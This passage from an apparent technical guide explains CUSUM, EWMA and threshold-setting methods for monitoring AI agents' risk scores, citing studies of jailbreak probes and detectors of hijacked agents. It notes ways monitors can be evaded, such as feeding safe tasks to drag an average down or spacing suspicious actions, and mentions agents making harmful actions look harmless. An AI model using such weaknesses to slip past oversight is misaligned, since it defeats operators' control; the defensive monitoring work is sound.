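The network's scores accumulated evidence at 0.78 per token, while Itkin estimates that the features contained 3.5 per token. Rescaling the log-odds would not close this gap, because ω would change to compensate. Itkin also compares the results with a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, from Lorden's formula. The running example shows that this formula is not a strict lower limit for an ARL0 as short as 100, so the tenfold gap Itkin reports is only a rough measure.

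### What happens without an allowance

If CUSUM subtracted only the normal mean from each score, the sum would tend to grow even while the scores stayed normal. This would mean setting k to zero for standardised scores, or subtracting 0.10 from the raw scores in the running example. The expected increment on normal data would then be exactly zero, so the sum would have no tendency to fall back after a few high scores, while the reset would keep it from going below zero. Without an alarm to stop it, the sum would average about 7 after 100 normal scores and about 25 after 1,000.

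Without an allowance (k = 0), Siegmund's approximation gives a false alarm about every 27 observations at h = 4, compared with about every 338 when k is 0.5. In the last column of the table, the sum without an allowance reaches 4 sooner, at action 11. But it was last at zero at action 2, so the estimated start of the change is action 3 instead of action 9.

Raising the threshold to about 17 would bring the average time between false alarms back to 338. Starting from a sum of zero, detecting a rise of one standard deviation would then take about 18 scores instead of about 8. Itkin's formula shows the same problem, since for normal scores evidence accumulates at a rate of 2k(δ − k), which is greatest when the allowance k is δ/2 and falls to zero when k is zero. In the running example, an allowance of 0.25 would give three quarters of the best rate.

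Zero is the right allowance only if the increments are already log-likelihood ratios, because their average on normal data is negative.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

Setting k requires a guess at the size of the shift. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) calls this choice somewhat subjective and says that CUSUM can perform much worse if the guess is far off. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations before an alarm for a CUSUM designed for a rise of one standard deviation, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. All three charts in the table watch for both rises and falls.

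| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM detects smaller rises much faster than the Shewhart chart, even when they differ from the rise it was designed for. But a rise of half a standard deviation only brings the expected increment up to zero, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random variation. For a rise of three standard deviations, the ordinary CUSUM is slightly slower than the Shewhart chart, and operators often run both.

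With the head start in the last column, the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero. This suits an agent that has just restarted after an alarm, when the cause may still be present. The shorter delays apply only if the change is present from the first score.

Another option is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different shift. On the sixteen scores, CUSUMs designed for rises of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations are at 3.4, 5.1 and 3.2 log-likelihood units at action 15. The highest is the one designed for the correct rise, 1 standard deviation. Each extra CUSUM adds false alarms, so they all need higher thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. If three CUSUMs each have an ARL0 of 1,000, their combined ARL0 could be as low as about 330.

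*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder version of the problem. When a swarm of robots changes formation, their movements become correlated in unknown directions. The method estimates those directions from a sliding window of data and, if the number of directions is also unknown, runs several detectors in parallel. An exact CUSUM serves only as a benchmark, because it requires the new correlation pattern to be specified in advance.

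The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) takes the maximum over the size of the change as well as its starting point. For a rise in the mean of normal scores, the statistic is

Gₜ = max over m of (sum of the last m scores)² / (2m)

counting only windows with a positive sum. At action 15 the last seven scores add up to 8.6, which gives 8.6²/14 = 5.3. No other window gives more, so the method also dates the change to action 9, and it estimates the rise at 8.6/7 = 1.23 standard deviations.

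*Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) explains that the GLR's delay grows at the same rate as that of a CUSUM set to the true shift, whatever the shift's size. Lorden proved such a result in 1971. But searching over sizes gives normal scores more chances to trigger a false alarm, so the threshold must be higher. If the smallest rise of interest is half a standard deviation, Lorden's bound requires a threshold of about 10.2 to guarantee an ARL0 of 338, compared with 5.8 for a CUSUM with a known shift. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call the bound overly pessimistic, so in practice a lower threshold would be enough.

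The GLR also has to reuse the earlier scores at every step, because the best estimate of the shift keeps changing. This takes little computation for one agent's run of a few hundred actions, but more for a pooled stream from a fleet. Searching only a window of recent scores limits the computation, but it can miss a change so small that the evidence takes longer than the window to build up.

A mixture averages the likelihood ratios for several sizes of change, so no single size has to be chosen. With equal weights on rises of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the logarithm of the averaged ratio for actions 9 to 15 is 4.3. The logarithm for a mixture of three is at most log 3, or 1.1, below that of its best member. In the running example, each changed score adds 0.5 on average, so the mixture needs at most about two extra scores to make up the difference. *Multi-Chart Detection Procedure for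 Bayesian Quickest Change-Point Detection with Unknown Post-Change Parameters* (2017) cites a proof that both mixtures and the GLR are asymptotically optimal.

Lorden and Pollak later proposed a method that needs less computation. It estimates the shift from earlier scores and uses that estimate to evaluate the next score. Because the estimate never includes the score being evaluated, the result remains a valid likelihood ratio and keeps its false-alarm guarantee. For most agent monitors, two or three parallel CUSUMs or a small mixture would be a sensible first choice, since both need little computation and the operator usually has some idea of which rises would matter.

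### Watching for falls as well as rises

An unusual fall in risk scores can also be a warning. The judge may have stopped working and be returning zero for everything, or an agent may have found a way to make harmful actions look harmless. A second CUSUM with the sign of the score reversed detects such falls:

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

This sum never exceeds 0.5 on the sixteen scores. If the judge failed and returned zero for every action, each standardised score would be −2 and add 1.5 to the sum, so the alarm would come on the third such score. The Shewhart chart would never detect this failure, because no risk score can reach the chart's lower limit.

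Watching both directions roughly doubles the number of false alarms. In the running example, it cuts ARL0 from about 338 to about 169. The operator can raise h to compensate. The two sums can have different allowances and thresholds, which makes sense when the operator would respond to a fall by checking the judge and to a rise by pausing the agent. If normal scores are close to zero, they have little room to fall, so the lower CUSUM may miss a broken judge.

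## How does an EWMA chart work, and when is it preferable to CUSUM?

S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959. The chart tracks an average that gives older scores progressively less weight, and raises an alarm when that average moves too far from the baseline mean. With suitable settings, it detects changes about as quickly as CUSUM, and it is easier to explain. Its main weakness is that a run of low scores can delay its response to a later rise.

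### The average and its limits

The average E starts at zero. After each standardised score z, the monitor computes

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

The smoothing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the newest score's share of the average. A score from j steps ago has a weight of λ(1 − λ)ʲ. With λ = 0.2, the newest score gets 20% of the weight, the one before it gets 16%, and the ten most recent scores together get 89%.

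Averaging cancels some of the noise, so E varies less than a single score. If the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the variances of the weighted scores add up to a geometric series:

variance of Eₜ = λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ]

The chart raises an alarm when E is more than L of its own standard deviations from zero. The exact limits use the whole formula, while the long-run limits leave out the bracket, which approaches 1 as scores accumulate. For λ = 0.2, the long-run standard deviation is √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3, so L = 2.7 puts the limits at ±0.90.

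The choice between exact and long-run limits matters only for the first few scores. The exact upper limit starts at 0.54, which the EWMA reaches if the first score is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Under the long-run limit, the first score would have to be 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) uses the exact limits in its benchmark chart and notes that they speed up the chart's initial response. This helps when an agent begins a session already compromised, for example by a poisoned memory.

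The table applies the chart to the sixteen invented scores.

| Action | Standardised score | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.11 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −0.09 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
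| 11 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.90 |

The average reaches 0.99 at action 15, so the EWMA chart raises its alarm at the same action as CUSUM. But it gives fewer false alarms. When both charts watch for shifts in either direction, this EWMA chart gives a false alarm about every 240 normal scores, compared with about every 169 for CUSUM.

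### Which λ suits which change

A smaller λ gives older scores more weight. A plain average of the last (2 − λ)/λ scores has the same variance as the EWMA, so λ = 0.05 corresponds to a window of 39 scores, λ = 0.2 to 9 and λ = 0.4 to 4. At λ = 1 the chart uses only the latest score and is the same as a Shewhart chart.

A long memory averages out more noise, which lets the operator set tighter limits and detect smaller changes. But each new score moves the average less, so a large change takes longer to detect. The next table gives the average number of scores before an alarm for two-sided charts with normally distributed scores, with the change present from the first score. The EWMA charts have long-run limits set for an ARL0 of 500. The CUSUM chart is the one from the previous section, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

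| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 41.8 | 71.2 | 38 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a rise of one standard deviation, any λ from 0.1 to 0.2 works about equally well. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) also found that longer memory (a smaller λ) works better for small shifts. For a rise of half a standard deviation, λ = 0.152 had the shortest detection delays of the charts compared, ahead of λ = 0.206.

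Many agent sessions end after a few dozen actions, so results for short runs are also relevant. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) studied short production runs in which the monitored quantity is a ratio of two measurements. When the two measurements had the same, fairly high variability and their ratio rose by 1% to 5%, an EWMA chart cut the average time to an alarm by about 15–40% compared with a Shewhart chart. For rises of 10% or more, both charts raised the alarm within one or two inspections.

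### Small, large and gradual changes

The CUSUM in the table is designed for a rise of one standard deviation, which puts it at a disadvantage against an EWMA with a small λ when the rise is half that size. With k = 0.25 and the same ARL0 of 500, Siegmund's approximation gives a CUSUM delay of about 31 scores, level with the EWMA at λ = 0.1. Knoth and colleagues criticise a series of published comparisons for this kind of mismatch, in which a new method beats a CUSUM or EWMA with the wrong settings.

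In the running example, an EWMA or CUSUM chart starting from zero needs a score 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, or a risk score of 0.325, to raise an alarm on that score alone. The Shewhart chart raises an alarm at 0.25, so it usefully complements an EWMA as well as a CUSUM.

Neither method is clearly better at detecting gradual changes. If the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation with each action and there is no noise, the EWMA reaches its limit on the 13th action of the rise and the CUSUM on the 14th. If the rise is five times slower, the CUSUM reaches its limit on the 45th action and the EWMA on the 49th. The EWMA lags a steady rise by about (1 − λ)/λ actions, which is four here. The CUSUM starts to grow only once the mean passes the allowance, and then adds up the excess.

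### Inertia

If the scores have recently been low, the EWMA starts below zero and takes longer to signal a rise. Suppose it has fallen to −0.85, just inside the lower limit, and an attack then makes every score 2. The average goes to −0.28, 0.18, 0.54, 0.83 and 1.07, so the alarm comes on the fifth score. If the average had started at zero, the alarm would have come on the third. A CUSUM for rises needs at most three such scores, however low the earlier ones were, because its sum never falls below zero.

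An average rarely sinks that far by chance, but an attacker could push it down by giving the agent a series of very safe tasks before the harmful one. The operator can prevent this by resetting the average to zero whenever it falls below zero. The chart then detects only rises, so the operator needs a second average to detect falls.

Inertia also explains why the EWMA's good results in the table do not contradict Moustakides's proof that CUSUM is optimal. The table lists delays from a start at zero, which is the worst case for CUSUM but not for an EWMA without a reset. Knoth and colleagues prefer to judge charts by steady-state delay, the average delay when the change comes after a long normal period, because monitored processes rarely change at the first observation.

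They mainly criticize feeding one chart into another, for example by smoothing the scores with an EWMA and then running CUSUM on the result. In their simulations, with an ARL0 of 170, the combination detected a rise of half a standard deviation slightly faster than plain CUSUM, but only if the rise came within the first five observations. For a rise of 1.5 standard deviations, plain CUSUM was faster whenever the change came. They also fixed the first observation at different values and started the change at the second. When the first observation was very low, the combination took much longer to detect the change than it did from a fresh start, while CUSUM's delay stayed the same. They conclude that for any such combination, there is a simpler CUSUM that performs better. An operator who wants more smoothing before CUSUM should therefore lower the allowance instead.

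### What the operator sees

The EWMA is easier to explain than CUSUM because it stays on the scale of the risk scores. At action 15, the operator can see that the agent's recent average is 0.150, above the limit of 0.145. The CUSUM value at that point, 5.1, means little unless the operator also understands the allowance and the reset. A single EWMA can also detect both increases and decreases, as *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) notes, whereas CUSUM needs two sums. If the judge broke and returned zero for every action, an EWMA starting near zero would cross its lower limit on the third zero, as quickly as the lower CUSUM would.

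The EWMA also returns to normal sooner than the CUSUM once the agent does. If the scores returned to their old mean after action 16, the EWMA would drop to 0.83 at the next action, back inside its limits. The CUSUM, at 5.8, would take about four actions to fall below its threshold and about twelve to reach zero. But the last time the CUSUM was at zero gives an estimate of when the change happened, and the EWMA has no equivalent.

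An EWMA chart is a good choice for a dashboard, or when the operator wants one chart to detect both rises and falls. CUSUM is safer for triggering an automatic pause that an attacker may try to evade, unless the EWMA has a reset.

### AMDM: an adaptive average on simulated workflows

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) tests Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), a monitor for multi-agent systems that combines about fifteen metrics, such as latency, toxicity, user trust and cost, into five scores. One rule compares each score with its own EWMA. A second computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the combination of five scores is, given how they normally vary together. A sudden gain in efficiency together with a fall in safety could trigger the second rule even if neither change was unusual on its own.

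Shukla simulated event logs for software modernisation, data-quality checks and the drafting of credit-risk memos. He then inserted four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift, in which agents deviate from their specification. The results for goal drift are averages over ten simulated runs:

| Method | Detection time (seconds) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 | 4.5% |
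| EWMA only | 9.8 | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 | 0.9% |

The gap between AMDM and the EWMA alone is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that combining the two rules works better than using either alone, at least on the kinds of anomalies Shukla designed. The paper also describes 8,400 labelled events from a real office assistant but gives no separate detection results for them, so the times in the table are evidence only about the simulation. Those times also depend on how often the simulated agents produced events, and without that rate we cannot convert them into a number of observations.

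The study also does not compare an EWMA chart with CUSUM, because it has no CUSUM baseline and its EWMA rule differs from Roberts's chart. Roberts compares the average with a fixed baseline, while AMDM compares the newest score with the average. With the paper's default λ of 0.25, a lasting rise of one standard deviation produces a gap of 0.75 standard deviations on the first score, 0.56 on the second and 0.42 on the third, as the average catches up with the new level. If a score rises steadily, the gap with the same λ never exceeds three times the rise per step, so the rule is better suited to jumps than to slow drift, which it can miss altogether.

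The reported gains are also inconsistent. According to the text, AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across the anomaly types, but the table shows a difference of 6.7 seconds for goal drift. For safety violations, the paper's figures of 4.2 and 11.7 seconds differ by 7.5 seconds.

### When the half-life is in seconds

Everything so far assumes that the average forgets a little with each score. Developers sometimes make it forget with time instead, by giving it a half-life in seconds. If Δ is the time since the last score and T the half-life, the newest score has the weight

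λ = 1 − 2^(−Δ/T)

For a sensor that reports once a second, this weight is constant and the choice makes no difference. But an agent may take a second to read a file and wait ten minutes for a person's approval. With a 60-second half-life, the newest score has a weight of about 0.017 if it arrives 1.5 seconds after the previous one, and 0.999 if it arrives ten minutes after.

The fixed limit of 0.90 from the running example then fails at both fast and slow action rates. At one action every 1.5 seconds, a rise of one standard deviation would take about 133 actions to bring the average up to the limit, ignoring noise. At one action every ten minutes, the average would depend almost entirely on the latest score, and about 18% of normal scores would exceed the upper limit. An attacker could also wait between suspicious actions until the last one had almost no effect on the average.

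*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied a related monitor that adds a fixed amount for each bad event and lets the total decay over time. In Modgil's earlier experiments, a bug had left the time between actions unrecorded, so the total never decayed. The new study replayed 20 records of agents fixing software bugs, each 25 to 59 actions long, with different gaps between actions. The monitor modelled the agent's "frustration" with a half-life of 150 seconds and raised an alarm at every action where the value was 0.7 or more.

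| Gap between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The same behaviour therefore produced an almost constant alarm or none at all, depending on the agent's speed. Speed has the opposite effect on an EWMA, because a total grows when events come quickly, while an average gives each event less weight.

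To test whether the frustration model was responsible, Modgil built a simpler monitor that added 0.15 for each error, with the same half-life and threshold. It showed the same two extremes. With 60 seconds between actions, it raised no alarms because the total keeps only 76% of its value from one action to the next. Even if every action failed, the total would level off at 0.62, below the threshold of 0.7.

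A CUSUM on the same errors raised identical alarms at every time gap. It had to, because CUSUM counts observations and ignores the time between them, so this agreement doesn't show whether the alarms were useful. The allowance was 0.10 errors per action, while the error rates in the 20 runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.64. In most runs, the sum would have tended to rise even if the errors were an ordinary part of debugging.

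Modgil timed 65 gaps between an agent's actions in five debugging runs with a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. The median gap was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.9 seconds, so these runs were mostly in the constant-alarm range. A correction to the paper limits that finding to the setup he measured. In a companion study, frontier models in a production system acted more slowly, and in the shorter sessions the monitor collected too little evidence to saturate.

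Modgil's remedy is to raise an alarm only when the value crosses 0.7 from below, and not again until it has fallen below 0.5. This rule raised at most three alarms per run in every condition. In one live run of 32 actions, it raised one alarm, while the original rule was in alarm for 25 of them. The new rule prevents the constant alarm, but it still raises no alarm if the value never reaches 0.7. There is also no evidence that its alarms come when a person should step in. On the only run that people had labelled, it matched none of the moments that at least two annotators had chosen. For most agents, it is simpler to let the average decay with each action, as Roberts's chart does, and handle long gaps between actions with a separate rule.

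### Smoothing in production classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues train Anthropic's probe with a sliding window of 16 tokens, but they switch to an EWMA when the probe is running because it stores only one number instead of 16 scores. An EWMA with the same variance as that window would have λ = 2/17, or about 0.12.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Classifiers trained with neither smoothing nor a loss function that emphasises the most suspicious tokens let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced the number of successful attacks, and adding both reduced it most, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding against the full probe. A window of about 16 tokens worked best,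 and much longer windows did worse. Because the experiment varied the smoothing in training, it does not show how much the EWMA helps at run time.

An EWMA with light smoothing can go wrong on a long stream, as tests at Google DeepMind show. Kramár and colleagues compared two ways of using a simple probe on prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. One averages the probe's scores over the whole prompt. The other computes an EWMA with λ = 0.5, equivalent to a three-token window, and keeps its highest value.

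| Error | Average over the whole prompt | Highest EWMA value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% |
| Weighted overall error | 6.2% | 8.6% |

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A short harmful request barely changes an average over that many scores, but the EWMA responds to the most recent few and so detects it. However, taking the highest of 900,000 EWMA values also gives harmless text 900,000 chances to cross the threshold, which the researchers had set on short prompts. The EWMA did worse overall because their error measure penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

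A more elaborate probe, which learns how much weight to give each token within a ten-token window, missed 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts. Its overall error was 2.6%. Since it also reads the model's activations differently, the longer window can explain only part of the improvement.

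## How is the alarm threshold set?

The running example used a CUSUM threshold of 4 without justification. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Operators can count false alarms in more than one way, and a threshold that looks strict by one measure can be far too low by another.

### Ways to count false alarms

Statisticians usually fix ARL0, the mean number of normal scores before a false alarm. The actual number varies widely. On a Shewhart chart, it follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes. With an ARL0 of 370, such a chart has a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 39 scores.

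If each alarm interrupts a user's task, the chance of a false alarm during one run matters more than the average number of actions before a false alarm (ARL0). For a CUSUM that starts at zero, this chance is at most about n/ARL0 in a run of n actions. With an ARL0 of 338, the chance of a false alarm in a 50-action run could therefore be as high as about 15%.

A stricter goal is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the agent runs. A threshold of 1/α on an e-process keeps this chance at or below α. A CUSUM with a fixed threshold can't limit it, because the statistic will eventually cross any threshold even if all the scores are normal.

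A team that reviews alarms needs to know how many to expect each day. This is the number of scores produced that day divided by ARL0, so it doubles when the fleet doubles, even if every agent behaves as before.

A "1% false-alarm rate" can mean 1% per token or 1% of clean texts, and the difference is large in Itkin's study of hallucinations. The study's ARL0 of 100 tokens is a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70% of the clean texts would contain at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean texts would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

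The recurrent detectors' delays of 11 to 13 tokens exclude misses, which matter just as much. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Lowering the recurrent CUSUM's threshold, which reduced its ARL0 from 200 to 50, made it appear both faster and less sensitive. Its delay fell from 13.3 tokens to 9.0, and the share of hallucinations it caught fell from 32% to 19%. This is probably because Itkin counts an alarm before the hallucination as a miss, and a lower threshold produces more of these early alarms.

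### Siegmund's approximation

No simple exact formula connects a CUSUM's threshold to its ARL0. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) explains that exact values require the numerical solution of an integral equation. Siegmund's approximation needs only a calculator, which is why *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it. For a one-sided CUSUM on independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the mean number of scores before an alarm is about

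(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

Here δ is the true rise in the mean. Setting δ to 0 gives ARL0, and setting it to the size of an attack's effect gives the detection delay when the sum starts at zero. The 1.166 corrects for overshoot.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, b is 5.166. For normal scores, Δ is −0.5, so ARL0 is (e^5.166 − 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 338. If scores rise by one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5, and the delay is (e^−5.166 + 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 8.3.

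At h = 5, the approximation gives an ARL0 of 938, which is close to the exact one-sided value of about 930. That exact value is implied by the two-sided ARL0 of 465 in the earlier comparison with the Shewhart chart.

### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 scored actions a day, so the fleet produces 500,000 scores a day. Each agent has its own CUSUM, which resets only after an alarm.

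| Threshold h | ARL0 | False alarms per day | Highest chance of a false alarm in 50 actions | Delay for a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 1,480 | 15% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 533 | 5% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 26 | 0.3% | 16.3 |
| 11.3 | about 500,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 23 |

A threshold of 4 is unworkable for this fleet because it produces 1,480 false alarms a day, more than any team can investigate. Raising the threshold to about 11.3 cuts false alarms to one a day but nearly triples the detection delay, from 8.3 actions to 23. The longer delay is worth accepting for a more than thousandfold reduction in false alarms. Each extra unit of h multiplies ARL0 by about 2.7 but adds only two actions to the delay.

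Raising the threshold adds more delay when the change is small. If the mean rises by only half a standard deviation, Δ is zero and the formula reduces to b². The delay is 27 actions at h = 4 and about 155 at h = 11.3, which is longer than many sessions.

High thresholds also depend on an accurate baseline. If the true mean of normal scores is 0.105 instead of 0.10, a tenth of a standard deviation higher, ARL0 at h = 11.3 falls from 500,000 to about 65,000. The operator then gets nearly eight false alarms a day instead of one. Estimating the mean to within a tenth of a standard deviation, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 independent scores.

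An operator who can put a dollar cost on errors can choose the threshold that minimizes the total expected cost. The documentation for the statistics package SAS lists this as a third way to design a CUSUM, besides fixing run lengths or error probabilities. Suppose reviewing an alarm costs $5, the fleet suffers one attack every ten days, and each action an attacker takes before the alarm does $100 of damage. Raising the threshold h by 0.01 cuts the cost of false alarms by about 1% and adds about 20 cents a day in expected damage. The saving equals the added damage when false alarms cost $20 a day, which corresponds to four false alarms a day, a threshold of about 9.9 and a delay of about 20 actions.

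### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce alarms that are almost all false. Suppose one session in 10,000 is under attack, and the monitor catches 95% of attacks and raises an alarm in 1% of normal sessions. In a million sessions, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 normal sessions, so only 0.94% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 normal sessions.

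If the fleet in the example ran 10,000 sessions a day, each with 50 actions, it would face about one attack a day. At h = 11.3, it would get one false alarm a day and, at best, one real alarm. A delay of 23 actions is almost half a session, so an attack that begins late in a session may be over before the alarm.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect on agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They first audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

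They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic records of agent sessions, some of them hijacked by prompt injection. For the detectors they trained, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a language-model judge released by Meta, which uses its own decision rule to flag actions that serve a goal the user did not set. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a random attacked session scores higher than a random normal one.

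| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Normal sessions flagged | Real alarms if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network on tool sequences | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

At a 2% attack rate, about one in 13 of the logistic regression's alarms is real. At 0.1%, one in 250 is real, and at 0.01%, the same error rates would give about one in 2,500.

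The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of normal work the agents do. The regression flagged 12% of ordinary normal sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the benchmark includes to make detection difficult. If 2% of sessions are attacks, 11.7% of alarms are real when all normal sessions are ordinary, and 3.9% when all are hard negatives. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect a share nearer 3.9%.

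One detector, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 normal test sessions, but Abbasi and colleagues found that it had largely learned the templates that generated the data. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 825 sessions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were an attack, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

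### Why the best F1 score is a poor guide

Developers often choose the threshold that maximises F1 on a labelled set of attacks and normal runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of attacks caught. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the best threshold in the labelled set may be a bad one in deployment. Two invented thresholds show the problem:

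| Threshold | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged | F1 if half the runs are attacks | F1 if 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.027 |

The low threshold has the higher F1 on the balanced test set, but in deployment the high threshold's F1 is about fourteen times that of the low one. Matching the test set's share of attacks to that in deployment would help, but few operators know the true attack rate. Maximising F1 also puts no limit on false alarms, and the measured recall applies only to attacks like those in the labelled set.

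### Calibration on normal runs

It is safer to set the threshold from normal runs, which are plentiful. The operator collects runs that were not used to train the judge or compute the baseline mean and standard deviation. The operator then records the highest value that the detector's statistic reaches in each run and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima, as in E-valuator's calibration. This works for CUSUM, an EWMA or the raw score, and it needs no formula for the distribution of scores. Using each run's maximum also accounts for long runs having many chances to cross the threshold.

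The operator can choose between two guarantees. The weaker one limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 1,000 runs and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest maximum. The stronger one limits the rate for the particular set the operator collected, with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, with the same number of runs and the same limit, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum.

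Both need a minimum number of runs. Suppose the operator records the maximum from each of n runs and uses the largest as the threshold. More than a share α of future runs can exceed this threshold only if none of the n maxima fell in the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that no more than a share α of future runs will exceed the threshold, (1 − α)ⁿ must be at most 5%.

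| Limit on false alarms per run | Normal runs needed, average guarantee | Normal runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The fleet in the example would produce 30,000 sessions in three days, so a large operator can collect enough data. A small team with a few hundred recorded runs cannot certify a rate much below 1%. A large sample can also contain attacks. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, the fleet's 30,000 "normal" sessions include about three. At the minimum sample size, the highest maximum becomes the threshold, so a single undetected attack could push it far too high. For this reason, it is worth having someone inspect the highest-scoring runs before fixing the threshold.

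Calibrating ARL0 takes a different procedure. Itkin joined all the clean texts into one stream, ran the detector over it and reset the statistic after each alarm. The estimate of ARL0 is the number of tokens divided by the number of alarms. Getting within about 10% of the true value takes roughly 100 alarms. For the fleet's target of one false alarm per 500,000 actions, that would mean 50 million normal actions, or 100 days of data.

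When records are too short, the operator can simulate more by fitting a distribution to normal scores and drawing from it, or by using the bootstrap, which builds new streams by sampling the recorded scores with replacement. The bootstrap keeps the shape of the real score distribution but cannot produce a score higher than any in the records. The samples should be whole runs or long blocks, because neighbouring scores tend to resemble each other. In Itkin's data, ARL0 rose with the threshold about 22 times more slowly, on a logarithmic scale, than a calculation that assumed independent scores implied.

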